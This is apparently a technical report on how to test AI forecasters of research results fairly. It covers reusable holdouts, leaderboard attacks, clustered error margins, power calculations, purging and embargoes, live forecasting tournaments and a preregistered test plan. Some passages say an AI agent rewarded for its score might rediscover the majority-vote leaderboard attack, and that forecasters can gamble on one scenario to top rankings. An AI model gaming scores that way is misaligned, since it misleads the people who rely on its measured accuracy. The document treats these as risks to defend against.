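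*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses scores to learn about a test set's answers. An attacker submits many files of random answers, keeps the ones that score at least 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. With 200 files and 400 yes-or-no questions, the best single file would score about 57%. The combined file would score about 65%, but only 50% on new questions. A correction for 200 independent trials would therefore be far too weak.

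Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout (a holdout is a set of cases kept aside for testing). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the lab and the holdout. The lab can do whatever it likes with its development questions, and for each new version the algorithm does the following:

1. Compare the version's score on the development questions with its score on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, report the development score.
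3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 70% on the development questions and 69% on the holdout, the lab would normally get the reply "70%", which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If the prompt scores 78% and 69% instead, the reply might be "68.6%", which is the holdout score with noise added, and the lab would learn that it had overfitted. The noise limits how much any single holdout question can affect the replies. In theory, a lab can check a huge number of versions this way, as long as few of them overfit.

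The proven guarantee is too weak for most forecasting tests. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 14 million holdout questions to keep all the reported scores for 100 versions within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. The method may work well with far fewer, but a lab with 500 questions can't rely on the proof.

Another of their methods, SparseValidate, is more practical for a small test. It returns only "pass" or "fail" for each version and stops after a set number of passes. If that number is two, there are at most 211 possible sequences of results by the 20th version. Suppose the lab sets a passing score that a version with no skill would reach once in 10,000 tries, which is about 59% correct on 400 independent yes-or-no questions. The chance that the 20th version passes by luck is then at most 2.1%, however its builders used the earlier results.

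### The Ladder and what reuse has done to benchmarks

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 64%, a submission that scores 65.1% still shows as 64%, and one that scores 67.9% shows as 68%. Teams therefore can't learn from small changes in score, which are mostly due to chance.

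A version of the Ladder that needs no preset margin requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt tested it with their attack on 4,000 hidden answers. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated as submissions increased, while the Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as sampling error allows. But the protection applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A lab with 50 AI agents working on one forecaster should therefore have them share a single account.

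Ordinary competitors seem to cause much less inflation than the attack does. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 photographs and the final ranking used another 8,400. The top 50 submissions had slightly worse public scores than final scores, whereas overfitting would have made the public scores better. The difference could have been due to chance. The Ladder would have produced nearly the same ranking.

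Larger studies had similar results. In 2019, Roelofs and co-authors examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That year, Recht and co-authors made a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too. Recht and co-authors attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images rather than to reuse.

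Blum and Hardt suggest that such results occur because researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Forecasters of AI research probably have less protection against inflated scores. Under the majority-vote attack, inflation grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test cases, so small tests are more vulnerable. Some tests of research forecasts have fewer than 50 pairs, compared with 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test. An AI agent rewarded for its score might also discover a similar attack without anyone intending it.

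### Plans, logs and sealed answers

Preregistration means recording the plan of a test before seeing any results. For a forecaster, the plan would name its exact version, the questions, the score, the baseline, the rules for dropping questions, the end date and the threshold. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing any of these based on the results, and it exposes explanations that they invent afterwards. *QRAFTI* (2026), which describes an AI system for financial research, notes that pressure to publish encourages researchers to find theories for random patterns after seeing them.

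A plan can also make a test more sensitive. If the lab in the example had named only the second and fourth directions in advance, the Bonferroni limit would have been 0.05/2 = 0.025, and both directions would have passed, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.018. That limit would not be valid if the lab picked those two after looking at all ten.

Even with preregistration, a lab can register 20 plans and publish only the one that worked. A full log of trials prevents this, as long as the lab publishes it or lets someone else inspect it. The log also gives the number of tests for Bonferroni and the record of every forecaster for White's test. But a researcher may look at the data and then run a single analysis that they wouldn't have chosen if the data had looked different. The log would correctly show one trial and miss this choice, so only a plan written beforehand can rule it out.

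A sealed test set hides the outcomes from everyone who builds or selects the forecaster, so they can't adjust it to the test questions. The lab should score one final version on the set, once, and can then trust the score even if the log is incomplete. If the lab changes the forecaster because of the score, the set becomes development data, and the next version needs a new sealed set.

The outcomes of past events are hard to keep hidden, because researchers may remember them and a language model may have read about them. The lab's own unpublished experiments are safer to test on, provided that their results have never been in the model's training data or in records it can search.

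## How much evidence linked outcomes contain

Even a score from a sealed test set has a margin of error, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. If the n pairs in a test are independent, an accuracy of A has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of A. When Wen and colleagues tested their system on 45 NLP pairs, it was right on 29, or 64.4%. The usual interval is 50.5% to 78.4%, which just excludes the 50% expected from coin-flipping.

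That interval is too narrow for such a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For single scores they recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

[A + z²/2n ± z√(A(1 − A)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

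Here z is 1.96. The table gives this interval and exact p-values against 50% for the two small tests. A one-sided p-value counts only scores at least as good as the one observed, and a two-sided one also counts scores at least as far below 50%.

| Result | Accuracy | 95% interval | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, 29 of 45 NLP pairs | 64.4% | 49.8% to 76.8% | 0.036 | 0.072 |
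| Experts' majority, 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35.0% to 63.0% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| System, 21 of 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% | 46.6% to 77.8% | 0.081 | 0.16 |

Neither of the system's results is significant on its own in a two-sided test. Across both small tests, the system was right on 50 of 78 pairs, and random guessing would get at least that many right less than 1% of the time. If the pairs are independent, this is evidence of some skill, but the system's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from barely above chance to about 75%.

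### Comparing the system with the experts

The system and the experts judged the same 45 pairs, so comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Some pairs are easier than others for everyone, and a paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty. McNemar's test does this by using only the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong, and checking whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would.

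The system's lead of seven pairs could have come from several different splits:

| Only the system right | Only the experts right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

The lead is significant only if the experts beat the system on at most one pair. If the two were right or wrong independently, the system would beat the experts on about 15 pairs and lose to them on about 8, and a lead that large would often happen by chance. Anyone with the answers to each pair can run this test in one line of code. Chandrahas (2026) includes it in *evalci*, a free software package for comparing language models.

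The experts made 222 usable judgements, with five people judging most pairs. The same pair could mislead all five, so the extra judgements don't make the comparison nearly five times as precise.

### Pairs that share a paper or a breakthrough

The 45 pairs may also be linked, because one paper can supply several of them. Five methods from one paper form ten pairs, but the methods can finish in only 120 orders, while ten unrelated pairs could have 1,024 combinations of outcomes. Pairs from different papers can also be linked through a shared baseline or benchmark. Milestone questions are often linked more closely, since one breakthrough can settle dozens of them in a week.

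Linked cases form a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the forecaster's scores are within a cluster. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. When ρ is 0, knowing that the forecaster was right on one case doesn't help predict whether it was right on the others in that cluster, while a ρ of 1 means it was right on all of them or wrong on all of them.

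If each score has variance σ², the sum of m scores from one cluster has variance mσ² from the scores themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the links between them. Dividing the total by mσ², the variance without links, gives the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Effective sample size = number of cases / design effect

If a test has 600 pairs, five from each of 120 papers, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 600 pairs then carry as much information as about 333 independent ones. For a forecaster with 60% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 3.9 if all 600 pairs were independent.

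Each additional pair from the same papers adds less to the effective sample. With 20 pairs from each of the 120 papers, the lab would have 2,400 pairs but an effective sample of only 500, and adding more pairs from those papers could never raise it above 120/0.2 = 600. If the 2,400 pairs came from 480 papers instead, with five pairs each, the effective sample would be 1,333.

Even weak correlations greatly reduce the evidence in a large cluster of questions. If 1,000 questions about one year have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 11, and they provide as much evidence as 91 independent questions. If 200 milestone questions depend on the same breakthrough and have a correlation of 0.1, they provide less evidence than 10 independent questions.

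Real tests show links of this size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an AI coding experiment that ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, the 12 extra runs of each task added almost no information. The paper notes that its planned sample size had treated the runs as independent, and that only more tasks would make the experiment more sensitive.

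### Resampling whole clusters

A tester usually doesn't know ρ, and clusters differ in size. The cluster bootstrap avoids both problems by estimating the margin of error from the data:

1. From the 120 papers, draw 120 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every pair from each drawn paper, and count a paper's pairs twice if it comes up twice.
3. Calculate the forecaster's accuracy on this artificial test set.
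4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single pairs would make the range too narrow. White's test draws blocks of weeks to avoid the same problem. To compare two forecasters, the tester calculates the difference between them in step 3, which keeps the comparison paired.

Deciding which cases belong in the same cluster is the hard part. Two papers that test the same new optimizer are linked, and so are two milestone questions that depend on the same model release. A tester can group the cases in three separate ways, by paper, by topic and by month, compute a range for each grouping, and report the widest.

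This method needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the ordinary bootstrap and the standard correction for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. A Bayesian model that estimated the differences between clusters did better. The 45 NLP pairs came from five topics with 6 to 12 pairs each, and five topics are too few to resample. But if ρ within a topic were 0.1, which is plausible, the design effect would be about 1.8, and the 45 pairs would hold as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval for the system's 64.4% would then run from 45% to 80%.

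### How many pairs a test needs

A lab can work out the size of a test before running it. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose true accuracy is 60%, using a two-sided test against 50% at the 5% level. The number of independent pairs it needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Because of the clustering described above, the lab has to multiply the number of pairs by 1.8, which gives 349. If it compares ten forecasters and applies the Bonferroni correction, each test has to meet a 0.5% threshold, so the 1.96 becomes 2.81 and the requirement rises to 594 pairs.

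| True accuracy | Independent pairs | Clusters of five, ρ = 0.2 | Same clusters, ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 84 | 145 |
| 60% | 194 | 349 | 594 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,409 | 2,391 |

The 45 NLP pairs were too few to detect modest skill reliably, and a test that small exaggerates the skill of the modest forecasters it detects. A forecaster needs 30 right answers out of 45 for a significant result, and one with a true accuracy of 60% gets that many only about 22% of the time. When it does, its score is at least 66.7%.

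Comparing two forecasters with each other usually takes more pairs than comparing one with chance. If the true difference between the system and the experts is 15.6 points, and exactly one of them is right on about half the pairs, a paired test needs about 160 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions under typical assumptions, according to Miller's formula.

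### Gambling on one scenario

Links between questions also reward forecasters that take risks. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 that has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages its predictions under each possible president. A gambler answers every question as if one particular candidate will win. It will do very badly if the other candidate wins, but it is much more likely than the honest forecaster to rank first.

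Their simplified version replaces the election with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes", and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. They use another scoring rule, but Brier scores rank the forecasters in the same way:

| Forecast for every question | Score if heads | Score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
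| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecast of one half has the best expected score, but one of the gamblers will almost certainly beat it on a long list of questions, and adding questions makes this more likely. The correlation between a gambler's scores on any two questions is 1/9, so even a million questions provide no more evidence than nine independent ones.

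AI milestones are linked in the same way. A hundred questions about benchmark scores in 2027 might depend mainly on whether one new training method works at large scale. A forecaster that gives a probability near 100% that it will work could rank first in 2027 and last in 2028.

The winner of one forecasting contest about 2022 admitted to gambling this way, choosing answers that raised the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But the same problem can arise without a deliberate gamble. If a lab tests 50 prompts and some happen to make the model predict faster AI progress, those prompts will rank highest after a year of fast progress.

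The remedy is to test over several separate periods. In the coin example, a gambler beats the honest forecaster only if it guesses wrong in fewer than a quarter of the periods. With many questions in each period, the chance of this is 50% over one period, 12.5% over three and about 5% over ten. Paleka and colleagues add that the as-of date has to change as well as the resolution dates. A forecaster working in September 2024 makes the same bet on the election whether the questions resolve in spring or autumn 2025.

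Testing current models over several periods is difficult because a backtest that avoids their training data covers only a few months. A tester could cover several periods by using older models or by waiting.

### Outcomes that take months to resolve

When a lab trains its own forecaster, outcomes linked in time can also leak information from the test set into the training set. For example, a stock's return over the 20 days from Monday shares 19 of those days with its return over the 20 days from Tuesday. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) compares this overlap to a laboratory accident in which someone spills blood from each patient's tube into the next nine, so a measurement from one tube partly reflects other patients.

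Li (2026) shows the effect in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 daily returns in a series of random numbers, which nobody can do. The forecaster found the most similar case in its training data and copied that case's outcome. When Li divided the days into training and test sets at random, the forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.32 because the forecaster was copying from neighbouring days. Dividing the record into five unbroken blocks of time cut the correlation to 0.004. In another test, Li removed the training days nearest to each test day. The false skill was 0.34 with none removed, 0.07 with four removed on each side and about zero with 16.

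López de Prado recommends two ways of removing such links. Purging deletes every training case whose outcome period overlaps that of a test case. An embargo also deletes the training cases that begin soon after the test period, since they may still reflect what happened during it.

For example, a lab might train a forecaster to predict whether other researchers will adopt a method within six months of its publication. The lab has papers from January 2022 to December 2025 and tests the forecaster on those from the first half of 2024.

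| Papers published | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to June 2023 | Training | Outcomes known by the start of 2024 |
| July to December 2023 | Purged | Outcomes depend partly on events in early 2024 |
| January to June 2024 | Test | Last outcomes known in December 2024 |
| July to December 2024 | Purged | Outcome periods overlap those of the test papers |
| January to June 2025 | Embargoed | Papers still reflect the events of 2024 |
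| July to December 2025 | Training | Outcomes known by June 2026 |

López de Prado suggests that an embargo of about 1% of the record is often enough. Here that would be two weeks, which is far too short for a field in which researchers take months to respond to each other's papers. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses an embargo at least as long as the forecast horizon and fixes it before the evaluation, so that nobody can tune it to improve the score. Inputs that cover a long past period can also require a longer gap. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) leaves 140 trading days between the training period and the validation period used to calibrate the forecasts, and another 140 between validation and test. It forecasts at most 20 days ahead, but some of its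 inputs summarize the previous 60 days.

A walk-forward test trains only on data from before the test period. In this example, the lab would train on the papers up to June 2023 and test on those from the first half of 2024. It would then add the papers from the second half of 2023 to the training set, test on the second half of 2024, and so on. The lab still needs the six-month gap before each test period, because a forecaster working on 1 January 2024 could not have known the outcomes of papers from the previous autumn.

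López de Prado objects that a walk-forward test uses only one history, that its earliest forecasts rely on little training data, and that its result depends on the order of events. A stock-trading strategy trained from 2007 onwards would have learned from the crash first and then from a long rally. By 2017 it would mostly have recommended buying. If the decade had run backwards, the same strategy would have learned from the rally before trading through the crash.

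He prefers to divide the record into several periods and test on every combination of them, applying purging and an embargo each time. Six periods, tested two at a time, give 15 splits, which combine into five complete backtests. This uses the data more fully and shows how much the score depends on the training set. But all five backtests cover the same events, so they can't replace separate periods as a way to expose a forecaster that gambles.

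Training on later data is also riskier in AI research than in finance. The effect of one day's price on later prices usually fades, while later papers still mention the methods that worked well. A paper from late 2025 may use the successful methods of 2024 as baselines, and no embargo of reasonable length would prevent a forecaster from learning which methods succeeded. Li argues more generally that an embargo can't fix a test when conditions change, because a forecaster trained on later data has already seen the conditions it is being tested in. A lab that wants to know how its forecaster would have performed in real use should therefore rely on the walk-forward test. It could use the other splits to choose settings, as long as it keeps the final periods out of those splits.

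Li also proves that in a walk-forward test, the share of the record used to train the first forecaster and the share used for testing can't add up to more than 100%. A lab that trains its first forecaster on 40% of its papers can test on at most 60%, or less once it allows for the gaps.

### When the dominant method changes

The calculations so far assume that the future will belong to the same regime as the test period, meaning that the same relationships will hold. In AI research, a regime may end when a new training method takes over. A forecaster validated while labs improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining may have learned that adding data and parameters helps more than cleverer training methods. That rule would have been less reliable for predicting which experiments would succeed once reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became a major source of progress.

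Adding more questions about the old method can't show how accurate a forecaster will be on a new one. Suppose a forecaster is right on 75% of pairs about the old method but would be right on only 55% about the new one. With 400 independent pairs about the old method, the score's margin of error is about 4 points. With 10,000, the margin is less than 1 point, but the score is still 75%, so the lab becomes more confident in a number that doesn't apply to the new method.

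Li gives a lower limit for the error this can cause. If two situations produce identical results in the tested part of a record but accuracy differs by Δ in the untested part, then in at least one of them any estimate of overall accuracy will be wrong by at least:

Untested share × Δ/2

When a new method takes over, all of the forecaster's future work is untested. If its accuracy on that work could be either 75% or 55%, an estimate based only on the old results will be at least 10 points off in one of the two cases.

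Outdated knowledge may partly explain why fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on past idea pairs produced only a small gain. Wen and colleagues suspect that knowledge of recent research accounts for part of GPT-4.1's much larger gain. But GPT-3.5-turbo is also a weaker model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of outdated knowledge from that of lower ability.

A lab can look for this weakness by training a forecaster on papers from before a past change of method and testing it on papers from afterwards. Each change counts as roughly one case, however many pairs surround it, so a forecaster's performance across two changes is weak evidence of how it will handle a third. Results on pairs that involve the new method are much more useful. If accuracy has fallen from 75% to 55%, about 41 independent pairs of this kind give an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

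## Live tests and a worked test plan

Live tests of AI forecasters avoid the most serious kinds of leakage, but most questions in the largest tests are about topics such as politics, prices and court cases, and only a few are about AI.

Metaculus runs one of these tests, FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and bots (automated AI forecasters) answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave an event 64%, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots would score −6.5. Metaculus has picked the bot team using other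 questions, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the shared ones.

The bot team trailed the professionals by 17.7 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.0 in the second. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.1 points.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

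The gap and the p-value of 0.935 together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from the bots being 6.5 points behind to 6.0 points ahead. Either the professionals or the bots could still have a useful lead, and the p-value doesn't mean that the two teams are 93.5% likely to be equal. The interval excludes gaps as large as those of 2025, which is much stronger evidence of progress than the high p-value.

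A non-significant result can hide a real gap. In an earlier season, the last quarter of 2024, the bots trailed by 8.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but they lost by about twice as much in the next two quarters.

To show that two forecasters are nearly equal, a tester has to run an equivalence test: choose in advance a margin too small to matter, then show that the difference lies within it. With a margin of 3 points, the usual version requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −3 and +3. The summer interval runs from about −5.5 to +5.0, so it fails. Even if the teams were exactly equal, Metaculus would need about ten times as many questions for an 80% chance of passing.

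ForecastBench's comparison has the same weakness. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for equal accuracy were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. This standard is easier to meet when there is less evidence, and with few enough questions, even someone flipping a coin would meet it. The institute notes that many of the intervals overlap substantially, and it claims only that parity is likely.

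The human scores are also old. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from data series such as share prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, found that the human score on market questions is based on 57 resolved questions, which 39 superforecasters answered once in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, up to 3,076 of them. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the market price's error on each question. Dominus found that the different mix of questions had almost no effect on the comparison, but 57 questions still leave a wide margin of error.

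Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the price. Dominus reasonably argues that these two should be tested without the correction because others had singled them out beforehand.

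According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, since matching people who work alone doesn't imply matching a team. De Neufville (2026) has the opposite interest, as he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he says AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, but he still compares their recent tournament successes to "exhibition results". The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which should allow a better comparison.

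### Why general skill may not carry over

The best AI forecasters are probably close to professional level on general questions that resolve within a few months. A lab can't assume they are equally good at judging its experiments.

One reason is that a good forecast is often already available for general questions. ForecastBench gives most systems the market price, and Dominus found that this greatly helped its simpler models. Adding the price to the prompt raised their score from 51.5 to 68.1, on an index where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Unpublished research ideas have no market price or news coverage.

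Forecasting AI progress may also require different skills from general forecasting. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review the worst errors of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, and the main weaknesses concerned people and institutions. The agent once gave a 72% chance to a strike by Nigerian lecturers, which didn't happen, because it took a union leader's threat at face value. Fixing this weakness would improve a forecaster's general score but wouldn't help it predict whether a new optimizer lowers the loss.

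Some habits could carry over, such as considering how a forecast might be wrong. Their best forecaster did this far more often than the single agents. But AI forecasters that match top humans on ordinary questions have underestimated AI milestones, so at least some of the skill seems specific to a field. A high place in a general tournament is a good reason to test a forecaster on research ideas, but it can't replace that test.

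### Whether gains in backtests survive

Live results come too slowly to guide a forecaster's development, and the questions and competing bots change in the meantime. FutureSearch therefore develops its forecaster on resolved questions and uses live tournaments as a check.

On the resolved questions, it compares each new version with the old one question by question. Its full system beat the best single agent in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, by 0.010 (margin of error about 0.003) on a score similar to the Brier score. These comparisons can also show details that would not be visible in a live ranking. For example, moving GPT-5.5 into its vendor's own agent software improved its score by 0.009 at four times the cost, while the same move made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a matched level of effort.

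FutureSearch's bot has done well in live tests. It ranked first of 163 bots partway through the summer FutureEval season. By November, FutureSearch (2026) listed it as second of 284, 20 points behind a leader with about 5,800. It placed between 1st and 17th in 11 of Metaculus's two-week tournaments from June to October, in the top 6% each time. On ForecastBench it ranked 19th of 506.

These rankings are strong evidence that developing a system on past questions can produce a good forecaster, because outside organizations wrote the rules and did the scoring. They don't show how much of the 0.010 lead carried over to live questions. The other bots differ from FutureSearch's in many ways, and a bot built on a strong model could rank highly even if the measured gains from its last ten changes were noise. A more direct test would be to enter both the single agent and the full system in the same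 tournament. With 300 live questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.007, so even a whole season couldn't reliably distinguish a lead of 0.010 from one of 0.005.

FutureSearch sells its forecasts and built the benchmark, so it has an interest in presenting the method as a success. It also keeps the details of its system private. But it acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly developing against it. Liptay and colleagues, who work there, also warn that their best forecaster's higher accuracy may partly reflect overfitting.

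Other evidence on whether backtests predict live performance is mixed. Chai and colleagues entered four weekly rounds of a live contest and report that their backtest scores were consistent with their live ones, but they compared the two for only one week. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to agree with its human crowd's forecasts. The new prompt scored higher than the old one in development but lower in a live season (2.76 points per question against 4.71). Matching the crowd is a different goal from predicting outcomes, so this result is a warning about the choice of target as much as about backtests.

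A lead can also shrink because the baseline improves. On a later set of 2,386 questions, FutureSearch's system was 0.016 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only 0.005 ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5. A lab should compare its forecaster with the best alternative model available on the day of the test.

### Ideas that never get a result

In a forecasting tournament, every question eventually resolves, whatever the forecasters predicted. But if a lab runs only the ideas its forecaster ranks highest, it gets no results for the rest and can't tell whether the forecaster is ranking good ideas too low.

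Suppose a forecaster ranks 1,000 ideas. The lab runs the top 80, and 32 (40%) succeed. The ranking could be excellent or useless, depending on how many of the other 920 would have succeeded. So the lab also runs 40 of those 920, chosen at random, and 6 succeed.

Each of the 40 random ideas stands for 920/40 = 23 rejected ideas, so it gets a weight of 23. Each of the top 80 stands only for itself and gets a weight of 1. The estimates are:

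Successes among all 1,000 ideas = 32 × 1 + 6 × 23 = 170

Base rate = 170/1,000 = 17%

Share of all successes that the top 80 contain = 32/170 ≈ 19%

Without the weights, the lab would divide 38 successes by 120 runs and get a base rate of 32%. That is almost twice the right estimate, because the top ideas make up two thirds of the runs but only 8% of the list.

The forecaster's picks succeed more than twice as often as the average idea. If it had no skill, a gap this large in its favor would appear less than 1% of the time. But it also rejected an estimated 138 ideas that would have worked. This may not matter to a lab that can do only 80 runs, since it could not have tested them all. It matters a lot if the lab wants to claim that rejected ideas are not worth trying.

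The estimate of 138 is rough because it comes from only six successes in 40 random runs, and one more success would have added 23 to it. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 40 runs from 7% to 29%, which corresponds to between 65 and 267 good ideas among the rejected ones. The base rate could therefore be from 10% to 30%, and the top 80 could contain from 11% to 33% of all the successes. The lab would need about 160 random runs to cut the width of the interval roughly in half.

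The lab can also give some rejected ideas a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as every idea has a nonzero chance and the lab records it. For example, it might run 20 of the 120 ideas ranked just below the cutoff, with a weight of 6 each, and 20 of the remaining 800, with a weight of 40 each. This makes the estimates more precise for ideas near the cutoff and less precise for the rest.

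Running a random sample of rejected ideas is unlikely to catch rare breakthroughs. If 5 of the 920 rejected ideas were breakthroughs, a random sample of 40 would include at least one only about 20% of the time. A lab that cares mostly about breakthroughs would need years of random draws to learn whether its forecaster was missing them.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even when the lab runs both kinds of idea, the forecast can affect the results. The lab will probably give a top-ranked idea to a better engineer, or tune it for longer. Suppose every idea has a 15% chance of working in one attempt. If the lab makes three independent attempts at each top-ranked idea and one at each random idea, the top group will succeed 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). A forecaster with no skill would then almost match the 40% and 15% success rates in the example. Every idea therefore needs the same number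 of attempts and the same computing budget, and the people or agents running the experiments shouldn't see the forecasts.

The effect is larger outside a single lab. If funders move money into a research direction because a respected forecaster expects it to grow, it will probably grow. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecaster gives a training run a 70% chance of failing and the engineers lower the learning rate in response, the run may succeed, and the forecaster will get a worse score even though the warning was useful.

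A lab can measure this effect by hiding a random half of the forecasts until the results are in. Suppose 30% of the recommended ideas succeed when the recommendation is hidden and 40% succeed when the staff have seen it. The 30% reflects the forecaster's skill at picking ideas, and the extra 10 points come from how the staff responded to the recommendation.

Predicting what will happen if a lab chooses a method is also different from predicting what that choice will cause. Suppose well-funded labs succeed 60% of the time and other labs 20%, whichever optimizer they use. If 80% of the labs that adopt a new optimizer are well funded, compared with 20% of the labs that don't, adopters will succeed 52% of the time and the rest 28%. A forecaster that gives those two numbers has correctly predicted how often each group succeeds. But the optimizer has no effect on success, so a lab that adopts it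 because of the forecast won't improve its chances.

Alexander describes the same problem with elections and the economy. Voters may choose the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after the opposition wins doesn't show that the win caused it. He suggests an AI forecaster could handle this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the choice. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

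Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. A lab can run a similar test with small training runs by training a model with and without an idea, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the idea's effect. It usually can't do this for its largest run or a decision to fund a whole program, so it should be more cautious about causal forecasts there.

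### A plan for 600 new pairs

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a forecaster can choose among changes to the recipe for its small language models. It plans to test the forecaster on 600 new pairs of changes, five from each of 120 research problems. The earlier calculation gave about the same number for comparing ten forecasters with chance, but testing whether one forecaster beats a good baseline is harder. If the forecaster and the baseline disagree on 40% of the pairs, and correlations within each problem make the 600 pairs equivalent to about 333 independent ones, the lab has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a lead of ten percentage points in accuracy.

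Before collecting any results, the lab writes down these steps and gives a dated copy to someone outside the team:

1. **Define the target.** The better idea is the one with the lower average loss over three two-hour runs, each with a different random seed. If an idea still crashes after two attempts at repair, it loses to one that runs. If both crash, every forecaster gets half a point.
2. **Draw the ideas at random.** Staff and AI agents write 20 proposals for each problem. A random draw picks ten of them and sorts them into five pairs, so ideas that the staff or the forecaster would have rejected have the same chance of being run as any others.
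3. **Fix the baselines.** The main one is the old statistical method of averaging the results of the most similar past experiments, applied to the lab's own records. The lab also records the choices of an untuned model and of three staff researchers.
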